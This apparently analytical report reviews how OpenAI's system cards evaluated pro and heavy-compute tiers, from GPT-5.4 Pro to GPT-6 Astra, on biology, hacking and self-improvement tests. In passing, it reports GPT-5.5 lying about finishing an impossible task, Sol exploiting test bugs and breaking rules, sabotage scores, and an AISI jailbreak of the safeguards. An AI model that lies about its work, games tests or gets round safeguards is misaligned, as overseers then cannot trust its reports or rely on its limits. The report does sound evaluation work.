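| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
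|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 94.3% | 91.3% | 94.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 44.4% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 51.4% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 77.1% | 68.8% | 83.3% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 85.9% | 84.0% | 89.3% |

GPT-5.4 Pro led on four of the five tests, though its lead on GPQA Diamond was negligible. The researchers warn in a footnote that the developers used different tools and software for the tests that allowed tool use. They extrapolated from these scores to virology and agentic biology tests that they had not run on GPT-5.4 Pro.

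The table also compares OpenAI's heavy-compute tier with its rivals' ordinary models, although Google had its own heavy-compute product, Gemini 3 Deep Think. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* reports that Deep Think scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2.

Readers soon pointed out that the problem was older than the post suggested. One quoted OpenAI's statement that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3. The researchers then found the passage on proxies in the GPT-5 card and the earlier criticism from Brundage and Mowshowitz. They added a prominent correction accepting that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software around it, and withdrew their claim that nobody had raised the issue before. One of them also conceded that "SOTA system" would have been more accurate than "SOTA model".

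The researchers kept their recommendations for three reasons. First, the complete system can be more dangerous than the model alone, and OpenAI seems to consider Pro more capable, judging by its price and marketing. Second, outsiders cannot easily tell when OpenAI thinks a pro tier needs its own tests. Third, other developers also publish too little, so independent testing would be useful whatever Pro turned out to be.

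The correction removes the suggestion that OpenAI had released entirely untested weights. It does not show how much the extra compute added, and the comparison with Google and Anthropic could not show that either.

### GPT-5.4 Pro against GPT-5.4 Thinking

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* allows a better comparison because it gives scores for both Thinking and Pro on twelve tests. OpenAI ran nearly all of them at "xhigh", the top reasoning effort, so the differences mostly reflect what Pro added beyond Thinking at its highest setting. The last column gives the equivalent gain for GPT-5.2 where OpenAI published one.

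| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Pro | Difference (points) | Difference for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (hardest mathematics) | 27.1% | 38.0% | +10.9 | +12.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 73.3% | 83.3% | +10.0 | +1.3 |
| BrowseComp | 82.7% | 89.3% | +6.6 | +12.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 52.1% | 58.7% | +6.6 | +4.5 |
| FinanceAgent | 56.0% | 61.5% | +5.5 | – |
| Frontier Science Research | 33.0% | 36.7% | +3.7 | – |
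| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 39.8% | 42.7% | +2.9 | +2.1 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 47.6% | 50.0% | +2.4 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.8% | 94.4% | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 93.7% | 94.5% | +0.8 | +4.3 |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 83.0% | 82.0% | −1.0 | +3.2 |
| Investment-banking spreadsheets | 87.3% | 83.6% | −3.7 | +3.3 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking would not have come first on any of the five benchmarks in the researchers' table, but the pro setting put OpenAI in the lead on four.

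More compute did not help on every benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* noted of GDPval. The gains also varied between generations, so measurements of one pro tier are a poor guide to the next. Pro added 10 points on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-5.4 but barely 1 for GPT-5.2, although OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 Pro at a lower reasoning effort on that test. On the spreadsheet tasks, Pro raised GPT-5.2's score and apparently lowered GPT-5.4's.

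None of the twelve tests measures a dangerous capability directly, and OpenAI gave no Pro scores for coding or computer use, which are closer to hacking. The GPT-5.4 card does include one relevant result from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. Apollo scored GPT-5.4 Thinking's ability to carry out sabotage in a simple simulation at 0.56 on average and 0.74 for the best of ten attempts. A pro tier that chose perfectly among ten such attempts could score 0.74 with the same weights.

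In biology, a small gain over Thinking could have taken GPT-5.4 Pro past one of OpenAI's warning signs. The March appendix gives Thinking's score on TroubleshootingBench, a test of errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, as 35.75%. That is about one question in 156 short of the indicative threshold of 36.4%. On faulty published protocols, Thinking scored 42.5% against the experts' consensus score of 54%, and a typical pro gain would probably not have closed that gap. Both of Thinking's scores are averages for single attempts, whereas its score for practical laboratory knowledge is already a majority vote of 32 attempts, as it was for o1.

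### Whether OpenAI tested Pro privately

The title of the March post is stronger than its evidence supports. The researchers found no public safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro, but they acknowledged in the text that OpenAI might have tested it internally. They also said they would bet "significant money" against OpenAI having run tests as thorough as those in the Thinking card.

They are probably right, since OpenAI openly skipped most of the tests for GPT-5 Pro. It is less likely that OpenAI did no safety testing at all, because it had run GPT-5.4 Pro on a dozen capability benchmarks by launch day and had tested an earlier pro tier in biology. But there is no public evidence that it ran any biology tests on GPT-5.4 Pro.

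Private tests could have been enough for OpenAI to make a sound decision, but they would not have helped the LAB-Bench researchers, who had an unexpectedly high score and nothing to check it against. Outsiders who use system cards to judge how quickly dangerous capabilities are advancing would have underestimated the best system on sale by an unknown amount.

### The argument that the same safeguards applied

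Even if OpenAI ran no safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, this may have made little practical difference. OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in both biology and cybersecurity, so only a result that pointed to Critical would have changed the safeguards, as with GPT-5 Pro in biology. The cybersecurity safeguards included a classifier that detects conversations about the subject and a second model that determines whether the user may see the reply. OpenAI described them for "GPT-5.4" without naming Pro, but it would be odd if they didn't cover its most capable product. The two researchers also thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because of such safeguards.

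This is a good argument for GPT-5.4 Pro, and for GPT-5.2 Pro in biology. It doesn't apply to GPT-5.2 Pro in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had rated the base model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, below High and so did not have to apply the safeguards for that level. The case for skipping a test there depends on how far below the threshold GPT-5.2 Thinking was.

It was probably some distance away. Of the 15 simulated networks in the GPT-5.4 card, GPT-5.4 Thinking broke into 11 and GPT-5.2 Thinking broke into 7. GPT-5.2 Thinking failed on another 4, and OpenAI assumed, without a full test, that it would fail on the remaining 4. These results already allowed for 16 attempts per network, so a pro tier that only selected among 16 attempts would have been unlikely to pass many more.

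Longer attempts might have made more difference. On CVE-Bench, the test of breaking into web applications, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model. OpenAI pointed out that the older model could keep working after it filled its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). But OpenAI had rated that model below High too, so matching it would not have changed GPT-5.2 Pro's rating. OpenAI's conclusion was probably right, though a direct test of Pro would have been better evidence than this inference.

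The missing self-improvement results matter less, because OpenAI rated both base models below High in that category. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved only about 4% of a set of 20 problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects, so a pro tier would have had to do far better to perform like a mid-career research engineer.

The argument also holds only while the base model keeps its rating. In the March appendix, OpenAI decided that GPT-5 had not reached High in biology after all, relying on a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology lab work. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. OpenAI kept the High rating for its later, more capable models, but used the trial to justify rating GPT-5.4 mini below High.

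The trial partly supports OpenAI's relaxed approach, because it suggests that a few more points on a written test may not help a novice in a laboratory. However, OpenAI conceded that models might help more "in more optimized conditions" and wrote that this was not the relevant standard. That is hard to reconcile with its policy of testing at the highest-capability settings, since a pro tier is an optimised condition that a novice can buy. If OpenAI lowers a base model's rating on evidence from ordinary use, it can no longer rely on that rating to cover the pro tier.

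### Testing pro tiers from outside

The researchers proposed that an existing organisation set up a team of one to three people to test major models on the day of release if the developer had not published a substantial system card. The team would start with four ready-made evaluations: two in biology, one on attacking software that runs on blockchains, and Petri, a tool that automatically searches for misaligned behaviour. In a more ambitious version, the team would write new tests and look inside models for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The researchers expected cost to be the main obstacle, which their own $6,000 bill supports, but thought funders would be interested.

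One reader suggested a cheaper experiment to test the effect of extra compute. A tester could have another model choose the best of many GPT-5.4 Thinking answers, each with a summary of its reasoning, and compare that choice with a single answer. The difference would be a rough estimate of what a pro tier adds.

Refusals would limit both approaches, because outsiders have to test the public product. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% on the questions about practical laboratory knowledge, but 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals and other withheld answers as correct. An outside team testing GPT-5.4 Pro could face a similar uncertainty of nearly 19 points, which is larger than any gain OpenAI reported from the pro setting.

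## GPT-5.5 Pro: separate tests where OpenAI judged they mattered

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in ChatGPT on 23 April 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had launched seven weeks earlier, and its missing safety results had prompted the criticism in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*. In the introduction to the new card, OpenAI wrote that it generally treats GPT-5.5's results as strong proxies for Pro, which is the same model with parallel test-time compute. It tests Pro separately where that setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture".

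This policy is broader than the one for GPT-5 Pro, which made an exception only for biology. The new one covers the whole card, including dangerous capabilities, and allows exceptions in any area. OpenAI can also test Pro because it might need different safeguards, even if its rating would stay the same.

OpenAI did not explain how it decides which tests to run separately on GPT-5.5 Pro. It gave a specific reason for only one test, so readers have to infer its other reasons from which results it published. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5: The System Card*, thought relying on base results was fine in most cases.

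### The biology results

OpenAI has published Pro scores for all seven of its own biology tests. The April card shows some of these scores only in charts, but OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, gives the numbers.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Difference (points) | Baseline or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7% | 55.3% | +1.6 | Median expert 22.1% |
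| Faulty published protocols | 37.3% | 36.7% | −0.6 | Expert consensus 54% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 78.3% | 81.7% | +3.3 | Expert consensus 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 44.1% | 49.6% | +5.5 | 80th-percentile expert 36.4% |
| General biochemistry | 32.3% | 39.3% | +6.9 | A 30% jump over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Predicting protein binding | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.4 | 50% |
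| Designing DNA sequences | 13.8% | 16.5% | +2.7 | 80% |

Pro's gains ranged from zero to about 7 points. The protein test is a poor measure of what extra compute adds, because both settings scored close to zero. The two sets of protocol questions are similar in form, but Pro gained on only one.

The gain on TroubleshootingBench may also be smaller than it looks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on this test, lower than GPT-5.5. That contradicts GPT-5.5's 44.1% in the table, unless OpenAI was comparing Sol with Pro or using a different run. If GPT-5.5 did score above 48.0% in another run, most of Pro's advantage disappears.

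Additional training also helped more than additional inference compute on this test. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained on additional life-sciences data, scored 53.3% with about a tenth of Pro's inference compute.

As with earlier pro tiers, only a result that pointed to Critical could have changed the biology rating. The GPT-5.6 card classifies the four troubleshooting and laboratory-knowledge tests as signs of High capability, and protein binding and DNA design as signs of Critical capability. The Pro results that attract the most attention, on laboratory knowledge and biochemistry, were therefore not the most likely to affect OpenAI's decision. Pro was far below the threshold on both protein binding and DNA design.

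### What OpenAI did not test or report

Outside biology, OpenAI reported far less about Pro:

| Tests | Result for GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (breaking into web applications) | Run; slightly better than earlier models, as was GPT-5.5 |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Not run, because GPT-5.5 had saturated the test |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None reported; GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios |
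| VulnLMP (long searches for flaws in widely used software) | None reported for Pro by name |
| Four self-improvement tests | None reported |
| Outside tests by SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research, AISI and CAISI, AISI's US counterpart | None reported |
| Forbidden content, jailbreaks, prompt injection, accidental data loss, confirmations before risky actions, factual errors, deception, health advice, bias and chain-of-thought monitoring | None reported; base results serve as proxies |

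The gap in self-improvement testing is probably harmless. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching High in self-improvement, and Mowshowitz agreed that it fell short. He read its score from the chart as 1.7% on 20 problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects, down from 5.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Pro had more room to improve on a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, where GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%.

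The case for testing Pro's honesty is stronger. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. The higher rate makes it more concerning that a selector might favour false claims of success, a concern that already applied to GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI could have measured this by repeating Apollo's test on Pro.

### One question above the expert baseline

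The two settings fell on opposite sides of an expert baseline only on the test of practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI left Pro's passing score of 81.67% off the chart without explaining why, and reported it in a sentence below, marked "not pictured". A reader who looked only at the chart would conclude that no model passed.

Pro's lead is tiny. The test has 60 four-choice questions, according to the GPT-5.6 card, so Pro's score corresponds to 49 correct answers, the experts' 80% to 48, and GPT-5.5's 78.3% to 47. If these scores come from a single run at each setting, Pro beat the experts by one question and its base model by two.

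Sixty questions are too few to establish that Pro knows more than the experts. If the questions are treated as a sample of everything OpenAI might have asked, Pro's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is at least as uncertain. Even if Pro got two questions right that GPT-5.5 got wrong, and the reverse never happened, chance alone would put both differences in the same model's favor half the time.

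OpenAI labels both scores "cons@32", its term for the majority answer from 32 attempts, so GPT-5.5's score already includes some of the benefit of parallel compute. Pro scored 3.3 points higher when both used this 32-way vote, and the difference between one ordinary answer and one Pro answer could be larger. Neither score measures how often a customer would get the right answer on a single try.

How OpenAI counts refusals affects the score more than whether it tests GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.5 Pro. Counting refusals and partial answers as correct raised GPT-5.4 Thinking's score from 65% to 83.8%, an increase more than five times Pro's gain over GPT-5.5. OpenAI noted in the GPT-5.4 card that three earlier models beat the experts under this lenient count but scored below them when refusals were treated as wrong. Under the lenient count, models had been beating the expert baseline for months before GPT-5.5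 Pro.

OpenAI did not say which count produced Pro's 81.67%. It was probably the strict one, because the sentence reporting the score directly follows a comparison that excludes refusals, and the June card lists the score beside GPT-5.5's 78.3%. If so, Pro's score on the generous count would be at least as high, but OpenAI has not published it.

Pro may have gained its two extra questions by answering where GPT-5.5 had refused, rather than by knowing more. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.1% on the generous count and that GPT-5.5 had scored higher. If OpenAI counted refusals the same way for both models, GPT-5.5 gained more than three questions from the adjustment, enough that refusals could account for Pro's gain. Running both settings on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses would distinguish the two explanations.

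In July, OpenAI suggested that this test might be saturated and that the gap between Terra and GPT-5.5 could be noise. The two-question gap between GPT-5.5 and Pro could be noise too.

### Biochemistry and the missing GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI used a set of general biochemistry tests to estimate how much risk GPT-5.5 added beyond models that people could already use. The tests measure skills that OpenAI considers correlated with biological risk, but they do not measure weapons-related skills directly. OpenAI decided in advance that a 30% increase in score would call for further investigation.

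GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro 39.26%. OpenAI described GPT-5.5's 1.35-point gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking as modest and well within the limit. It included Pro's 8.29-point gain in the table but did not discuss it.

Whether Pro came close to the limit depends on what "30%" means:

| Reading of the 30% trigger | Score needed to trigger an investigation | Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking |
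|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 60.97% | 8.29 points |
| Relative to the earlier score | 40.26% | 27% |

OpenAI almost certainly meant percentage points, because it compared a difference of 1.35 points with the limit. Pro was far below the limit on that reading. But a limit in points is very lenient when the starting score is 31%, since a model would have to nearly double its score in one step to reach it. If the limit is read as relative, Pro was exactly one point below it.

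The trigger also compares each model only with its predecessor. Four successive models could each gain 8 points without setting it off, for a total gain of 32 points.

Most of Pro's improvement over GPT-5.4 Thinking came from the Pro setting, which added 6.94 points to GPT-5.5's score. The change from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 added 1.35 points. GPT-5.5's score would have been a poor proxy for Pro's here, which supports OpenAI's decision to test Pro separately.

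It also makes the comparison with GPT-5.4 Thinking harder to interpret. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's charts often showed GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro but left out GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers could not tell how much had really improved. For example, he described DNA design as rising from 13% to 16.5%, "mostly due to Pro", but that comparison combines the effects of a new model and a heavier compute setting.

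The objection is strong because GPT-5.4 Pro was already on sale, which made it the natural baseline for measuring what GPT-5.5 Pro added to the tools people could already use.

Ordinary benchmarks give some idea of the missing number. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) gives scores for both generations at both settings on four tests:

| Test | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro |
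|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 82.7% | 84.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 47.6% | 51.7% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 27.1% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| GDPval (professional tasks) | 83.0% | 84.9% | 82.0% | 82.3% |

The ordinary model improved more than Pro on all four tests. GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 0.3 to 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro. If biochemistry followed the same pattern, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored between about 37% and 39%. This is a rough guess from unrelated tests, but if it is right, GPT-5.5 Pro added little new risk in April, and customers could already buy most of the improvement in March, when OpenAI published no biology results for the pro tier.

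### A saturated hacking test

OpenAI's reason for not running Pro on the capture-the-flag challenges was sound but limited. Mowshowitz read GPT-5.5's score as 96%, so Pro could have scored at most 4 points higher. Allowing 12 attempts at each challenge also provided much of the benefit a pro tier might add.

But a saturated test cannot show that two settings are equally capable, and GPT-5.5 still had room to improve on other hacking tests. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which requires long sequences of actions, it solved 7 of 11 challenges at least once but succeeded in only 26% of attempts on average. A system that made the same attempts and always recognised a success would score 64%. Pro might have solved some of those challenges more consistently, as o3-pro seemed to do in mathematics and science. GPT-5.5's scores in AISI's tests were also still rising when it reached its token limits.

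CVE-Bench was a sensible test to repeat on Pro because it measures consistency, which pro tiers are meant to improve. By Mowshowitz's reading, the score rose from 90% to 93%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so Pro succeeded about three more times in 102 attempts. GPT-5.5's high score left little room for a bigger gain, and OpenAI did not discuss any difference between the two.

### Whether the test for Critical covered Pro

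OpenAI was treating GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so the important question for Pro was whether extra compute could raise it to Critical. The first way a model can reach that level is by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. To rule this out, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on widely used, well-defended software using "high test-time-compute setups".

In the main test, VulnLMP, GPT-5.5 worked with the source code of real software, including browsers, inside a program that could run many investigations in parallel for a long time. Automatic checks that OpenAI controlled determined whether a finding was real. A crash counted only as a lead, and the model had to produce reproducible proof that a flaw mattered.

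GPT-5.5 kept searching for flaws for several days and found credible ones, some of which gave it partial control over a program. It never produced a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI treated the result as evidence for a High rating and against a Critical one.

In several respects, this tested the model's limits harder than a single run of Pro would have. The search lasted days, explored many possibilities at once, and had reliable checks, which a pro tier usually lacks when it chooses an answer. OpenAI also concluded that the breadth of the search was not the main obstacle. If so, more parallel attempts would probably not have produced a working exploit.

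OpenAI identified the obstacle as judgement, such as deciding which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. Pro might help with this if it compares several lines of reasoning before each decision, and small improvements could add up over a search lasting days. OpenAI did not disclose whether the model used the pro setting at each step, how many runs it made or how much compute they used. The test is therefore good evidence about a single Pro answer, but weaker evidence about Pro running inside the same search program.

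OpenAI argued less directly that GPT-5.5 was below Critical on the other route, carrying out new attack strategies from a high-level goal. Its argument relied on GPT-5.5's weaker results at finding and exploiting new flaws. GPT-5.5 had passed 14 of 15 simulated networks, up from 11 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but those results could not show whether it had reached Critical. OpenAI had acknowledged in the GPT-5.4 card that the networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. Irregular's testing gave OpenAI's conclusion some support, finding that GPT-5.5 still lacked skills needed in real attacks, such as operational security.

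Mowshowitz accepted the High rating. He considered Anthropic's Mythos model Critical and thought GPT-5.5 could not plan and combine its skills as Mythos could. The rating was probably right for Pro too. But OpenAI rated Astra Critical just over four months later, so the Critical threshold was no longer far off. A few VulnLMP runs with Pro would have been worth their cost.

### The safeguards added for the API

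OpenAI held GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro back from the API on launch day, saying that API use required different safeguards, which it was still working on with partners and customers. It released both models in the API the next day, 24 April, and updated the card.

The update describes two measures against misuse for hacking. A company that builds a product on the API can attach an identifier to each of its users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. OpenAI also said it was working with customers who handle a lot of security-related or coding work. Some keep content that OpenAI's classifiers flag as a severe risk so OpenAI can investigate, and others share information about threats. The update applies to both settings and describes nothing specific to Pro.

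The current web version differs from the original card in ways the update notice does not mention. The original reported that the versions SecureBio tested had stronger biology guardrails than OpenAI's previous leading model, whereas the web version describes their behaviour as consistent with earlier models such as GPT-5.4. OpenAI also corrected the sentence that ruled out High capability in self-improvement, which had named GPT-5.4 Thinking instead of GPT-5.5.

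The argument that Pro was safe to sell depended heavily on OpenAI's safeguards. Expert red-teamers at AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Mowshowitz expected a similarly skilled team to need only modestly more time after the changes. OpenAI reported no separate safeguard test for Pro, although a successful jailbreak would also give an attacker Pro's stronger answers.

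## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6: how the newest cards report reasoning effort

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July 2026, the same day it changed pro from a separate model to a mode that developers switch on. The card covers Sol, the largest model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote that it would show "a curve across different levels of effort" instead of a single score, as it had already done in a preview version of the card.

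This goes some way towards meeting the criticism of o3-pro. A reader who can see how a score changes as the model thinks for longer has some basis for estimating what a heavier setting would do. But reasoning effort is only one way to spend compute, and the newest products also run several attempts or several agents at once. OpenAI's practice has also varied between the three cards it has published since July:

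| Card | Capability tests | Behaviour tests | Heaviest setup described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | Curves on many tests | Mostly one score per model | Searches for software flaws lasting several days, with many parallel lines of investigation |
| GPT-5.6 update (August) | Maximum effort | Lowest effort | Maximum effort |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Curves on many tests | Several at maximum effort | Ultra effort with up to 64 subagents |

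### The GPT-5.6 curves

OpenAI plotted results on two of the hacking tests against output tokens, and these plots are the card's most direct evidence about inference compute. SEC-Bench Pro contains 183 known flaws in two JavaScript engines, the browser components that run a web page's code. The model gets the source code and a broad description of the type of flaw, and must write a program that triggers it. OpenAI scored single attempts and said it wanted to measure how bug-hunting scales with inference compute.

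ExploitGym gives the model a known flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model must turn them into an exploit that runs its own code on the target. The benchmark has 869 challenges and awards no credit for partial progress. OpenAI plotted separate curves for two-hour and six-hour time limits, and reported that Sol did best for a given number of tokens.

OpenAI's commentary usually gives only the best score on each test, so the lower scores have to be read from the charts. Mowshowitz read two of these charts in *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, his review of the preview. On CVE-Bench, which tests breaking into web applications, he saw the score quickly reach 80% and soon pass 90%. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol's score rose rapidly past 70% with no clear sign of stopping. A single score from the low end of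 either curve would have understated what Sol could do.

The biology commentary gives no low-effort values either, but the best scores limit how large a difference reasoning effort can have made. The table includes GPT-6 Astra, the September model, for comparison.

| Test | Indicative threshold for High | Best GPT-5.6 score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
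| Faulty published protocols | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80% | 84.1% (Terra, counting refusals as correct) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

No GPT-5.6 model exceeded the threshold on the published protocols at any level of effort that OpenAI tested. Astra's result on practical knowledge depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The virology and TroubleshootingBench scores are well above their thresholds, but OpenAI does not say in the text whether this was also true of the lowest-effort runs.

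OpenAI was already treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and hacking, so only evidence of Critical capability could have changed those ratings. But OpenAI published no curves for its Critical tests. It gave one number per model for each of the three biology tests and described the hacking test, VulnLMP, only in words. Sol came closest to a biology threshold on a test of predicting whether altered viral shells will assemble properly. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.529 with the laboratory results, and the threshold was 0.600. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro have curves but no thresholds, since OpenAI ran them for information.

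The curves matter more for self-improvement, where all three models were below High and more effort did not always help. PostTrainBench Lite gives a model five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small open-weight model's score on a benchmark. The model chooses the training data and method, and gets no credit if it cheats, for example by training on the test questions. OpenAI found that at higher effort, both GPT-5.6 and earlier models sometimes optimised too narrowly for the benchmark, which it called a poor research decision that also hurt performance. Reporting only the maximum setting could therefore understate a model's research ability.

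Extra persistence can also make a measurement less reliable. When METR estimated the length of task that Sol could handle, as it had for GPT-5, it found that Sol exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules unusually often, so it did not consider the estimate robust. METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying partly on other tests and on incident reports from OpenAI.

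### Max, Ultra and pro mode

GPT-5.6 came with two new settings, according to Mowshowitz. Max lets the model think for longer than before, and Ultra also lets it start subagents that work on parts of the task. OpenAI's descriptions of the capability tests don't identify the last setting on each reasoning-effort curve, and they don't mention Ultra or the new pro mode. Those two may not fit on the curves, which track how much one model thinks. Ultra can use several agents, and developers choose pro mode separately from effort.

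The pro results in the card's tables are for the older GPT-5.5 Pro. On the test of designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 16.5%. Sol scored 13.7% two and a half months later, and Astra scored 11.3% in September. All three scores are far below the 90% threshold, so the difference did not affect the rating. But both newer models scored lower than an older pro tier, which makes it harder to treat their scores as an upper limit for their own pro modes.

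VulnLMP came closest to covering the heaviest settings. OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of multi-day search it had given GPT-5.5. Sol gained partial control through a flaw that GPT-5.5 had only managed to turn into a crash. Sol never produced a complete exploit, which OpenAI again attributed to the model's poor judgement about which leads to pursue. This was reasonable evidence that Sol was below Critical even with a lot of compute, though OpenAI didn't report token counts or the number of runs.

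Repeated attempts could also make up for much of the difference between models. AISI ran GPT-5.5 and Sol ten times each on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Sol seven times. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 20%, five attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^5), close to Sol's observed 70% rate for a single attempt. Ten runs are too few to pin down either model's rate, and a real attacker might be caught after the first failure.

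### The August effort slider

On 6 August, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers an updated Sol with a slider for how much effort it puts into a response. The release's card, *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026), gives OpenAI's clearest rule so far on which settings to test. OpenAI measured safety behaviour at the lowest setting, because most people would use that setting, and dangerous capabilities at maximum effort, to get "an upper bound of capabilities".

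This division is sensible because a developer who can test only one setting for capability should usually choose the strongest. But the PostTrainBench results suggest that maximum effort does not give a true upper bound on capability, and elsewhere in the same card OpenAI still called its results a lower bound.

Testing behaviour at the lowest effort is cautious if longer thinking makes the model safer, which is often but not always true. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the updated Sol followed OpenAI's policy 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, according to the table in the PDF version. OpenAI reported no such decline in trials with real users. The card has no self-harm results for the higher effort settings that subscribers can choose.

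OpenAI also limited testing where it thought new results could not change a rating. It skipped the viral-shell test because Sol had already fallen below the thresholds on the other two biology tests for Critical, and OpenAI decides by majority across the three. It did not repeat the self-improvement tests because it judged that the July and August versions had similar general abilities. For hacking, it tested near-final checkpoints and explained that it had added no training meant to improve hacking after that. It had used the same kind of proxy for o1, but this time the card included the explanation from the start.

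In the simulated network tests, the August Sol passed 10 of the 12 scenarios that had a result, while GPT-5.5 had passed 12 of 13. Sol failed one scenario that GPT-5.5 had solved, even though OpenAI gave Sol 16 trials at each and was testing capabilities at maximum reasoning effort.

### GPT-6 Astra at Ultra effort

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) is the first in which a named heavy-compute setting contributed to a Critical rating. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in both a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at Ultra effort with web access and up to 64 subagents. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

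Astra had a working browser exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build it had exploited lacked some of the released product's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several flaws in the kernel and used one to gain higher privileges on the system within 12 hours. Sol had never completed an exploit in VulnLMP.

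Here OpenAI tested at the highest system settings, as its Preparedness Framework describes. But it reported no matching run at lower effort or without subagents, so it is unclear how much Ultra contributed. Compute cannot explain all of the improvement, because Sol also had a lot of it in VulnLMP. Irregular tested Astra on a different set of real software and hardware, and the card doesn't say how much compute Irregular used. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but it broke into no fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If OpenAI had relied only on results like these, its case for rating Astra Critical would have been weaker.

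Astra's other hacking results suggest that ordinary settings deserve as much attention as heavy ones. On ExploitBench, where Sol's score had climbed with effort, Astra scored 100% at the lowest effort tested. OpenAI warned that that score was probably inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On it, Astra still took control of the program much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws.

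Astra again beat Sol on ExploitGym, especially at low token counts. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports Astra's score as 42.4%. For this card, OpenAI removed the time limit, capped only tokens, and used a newer version of the test without internet access, so the new curve is not directly comparable with the July one. If an attacker can get most of a model's hacking ability at low effort, charging a high price for the pro setting offers little protection.

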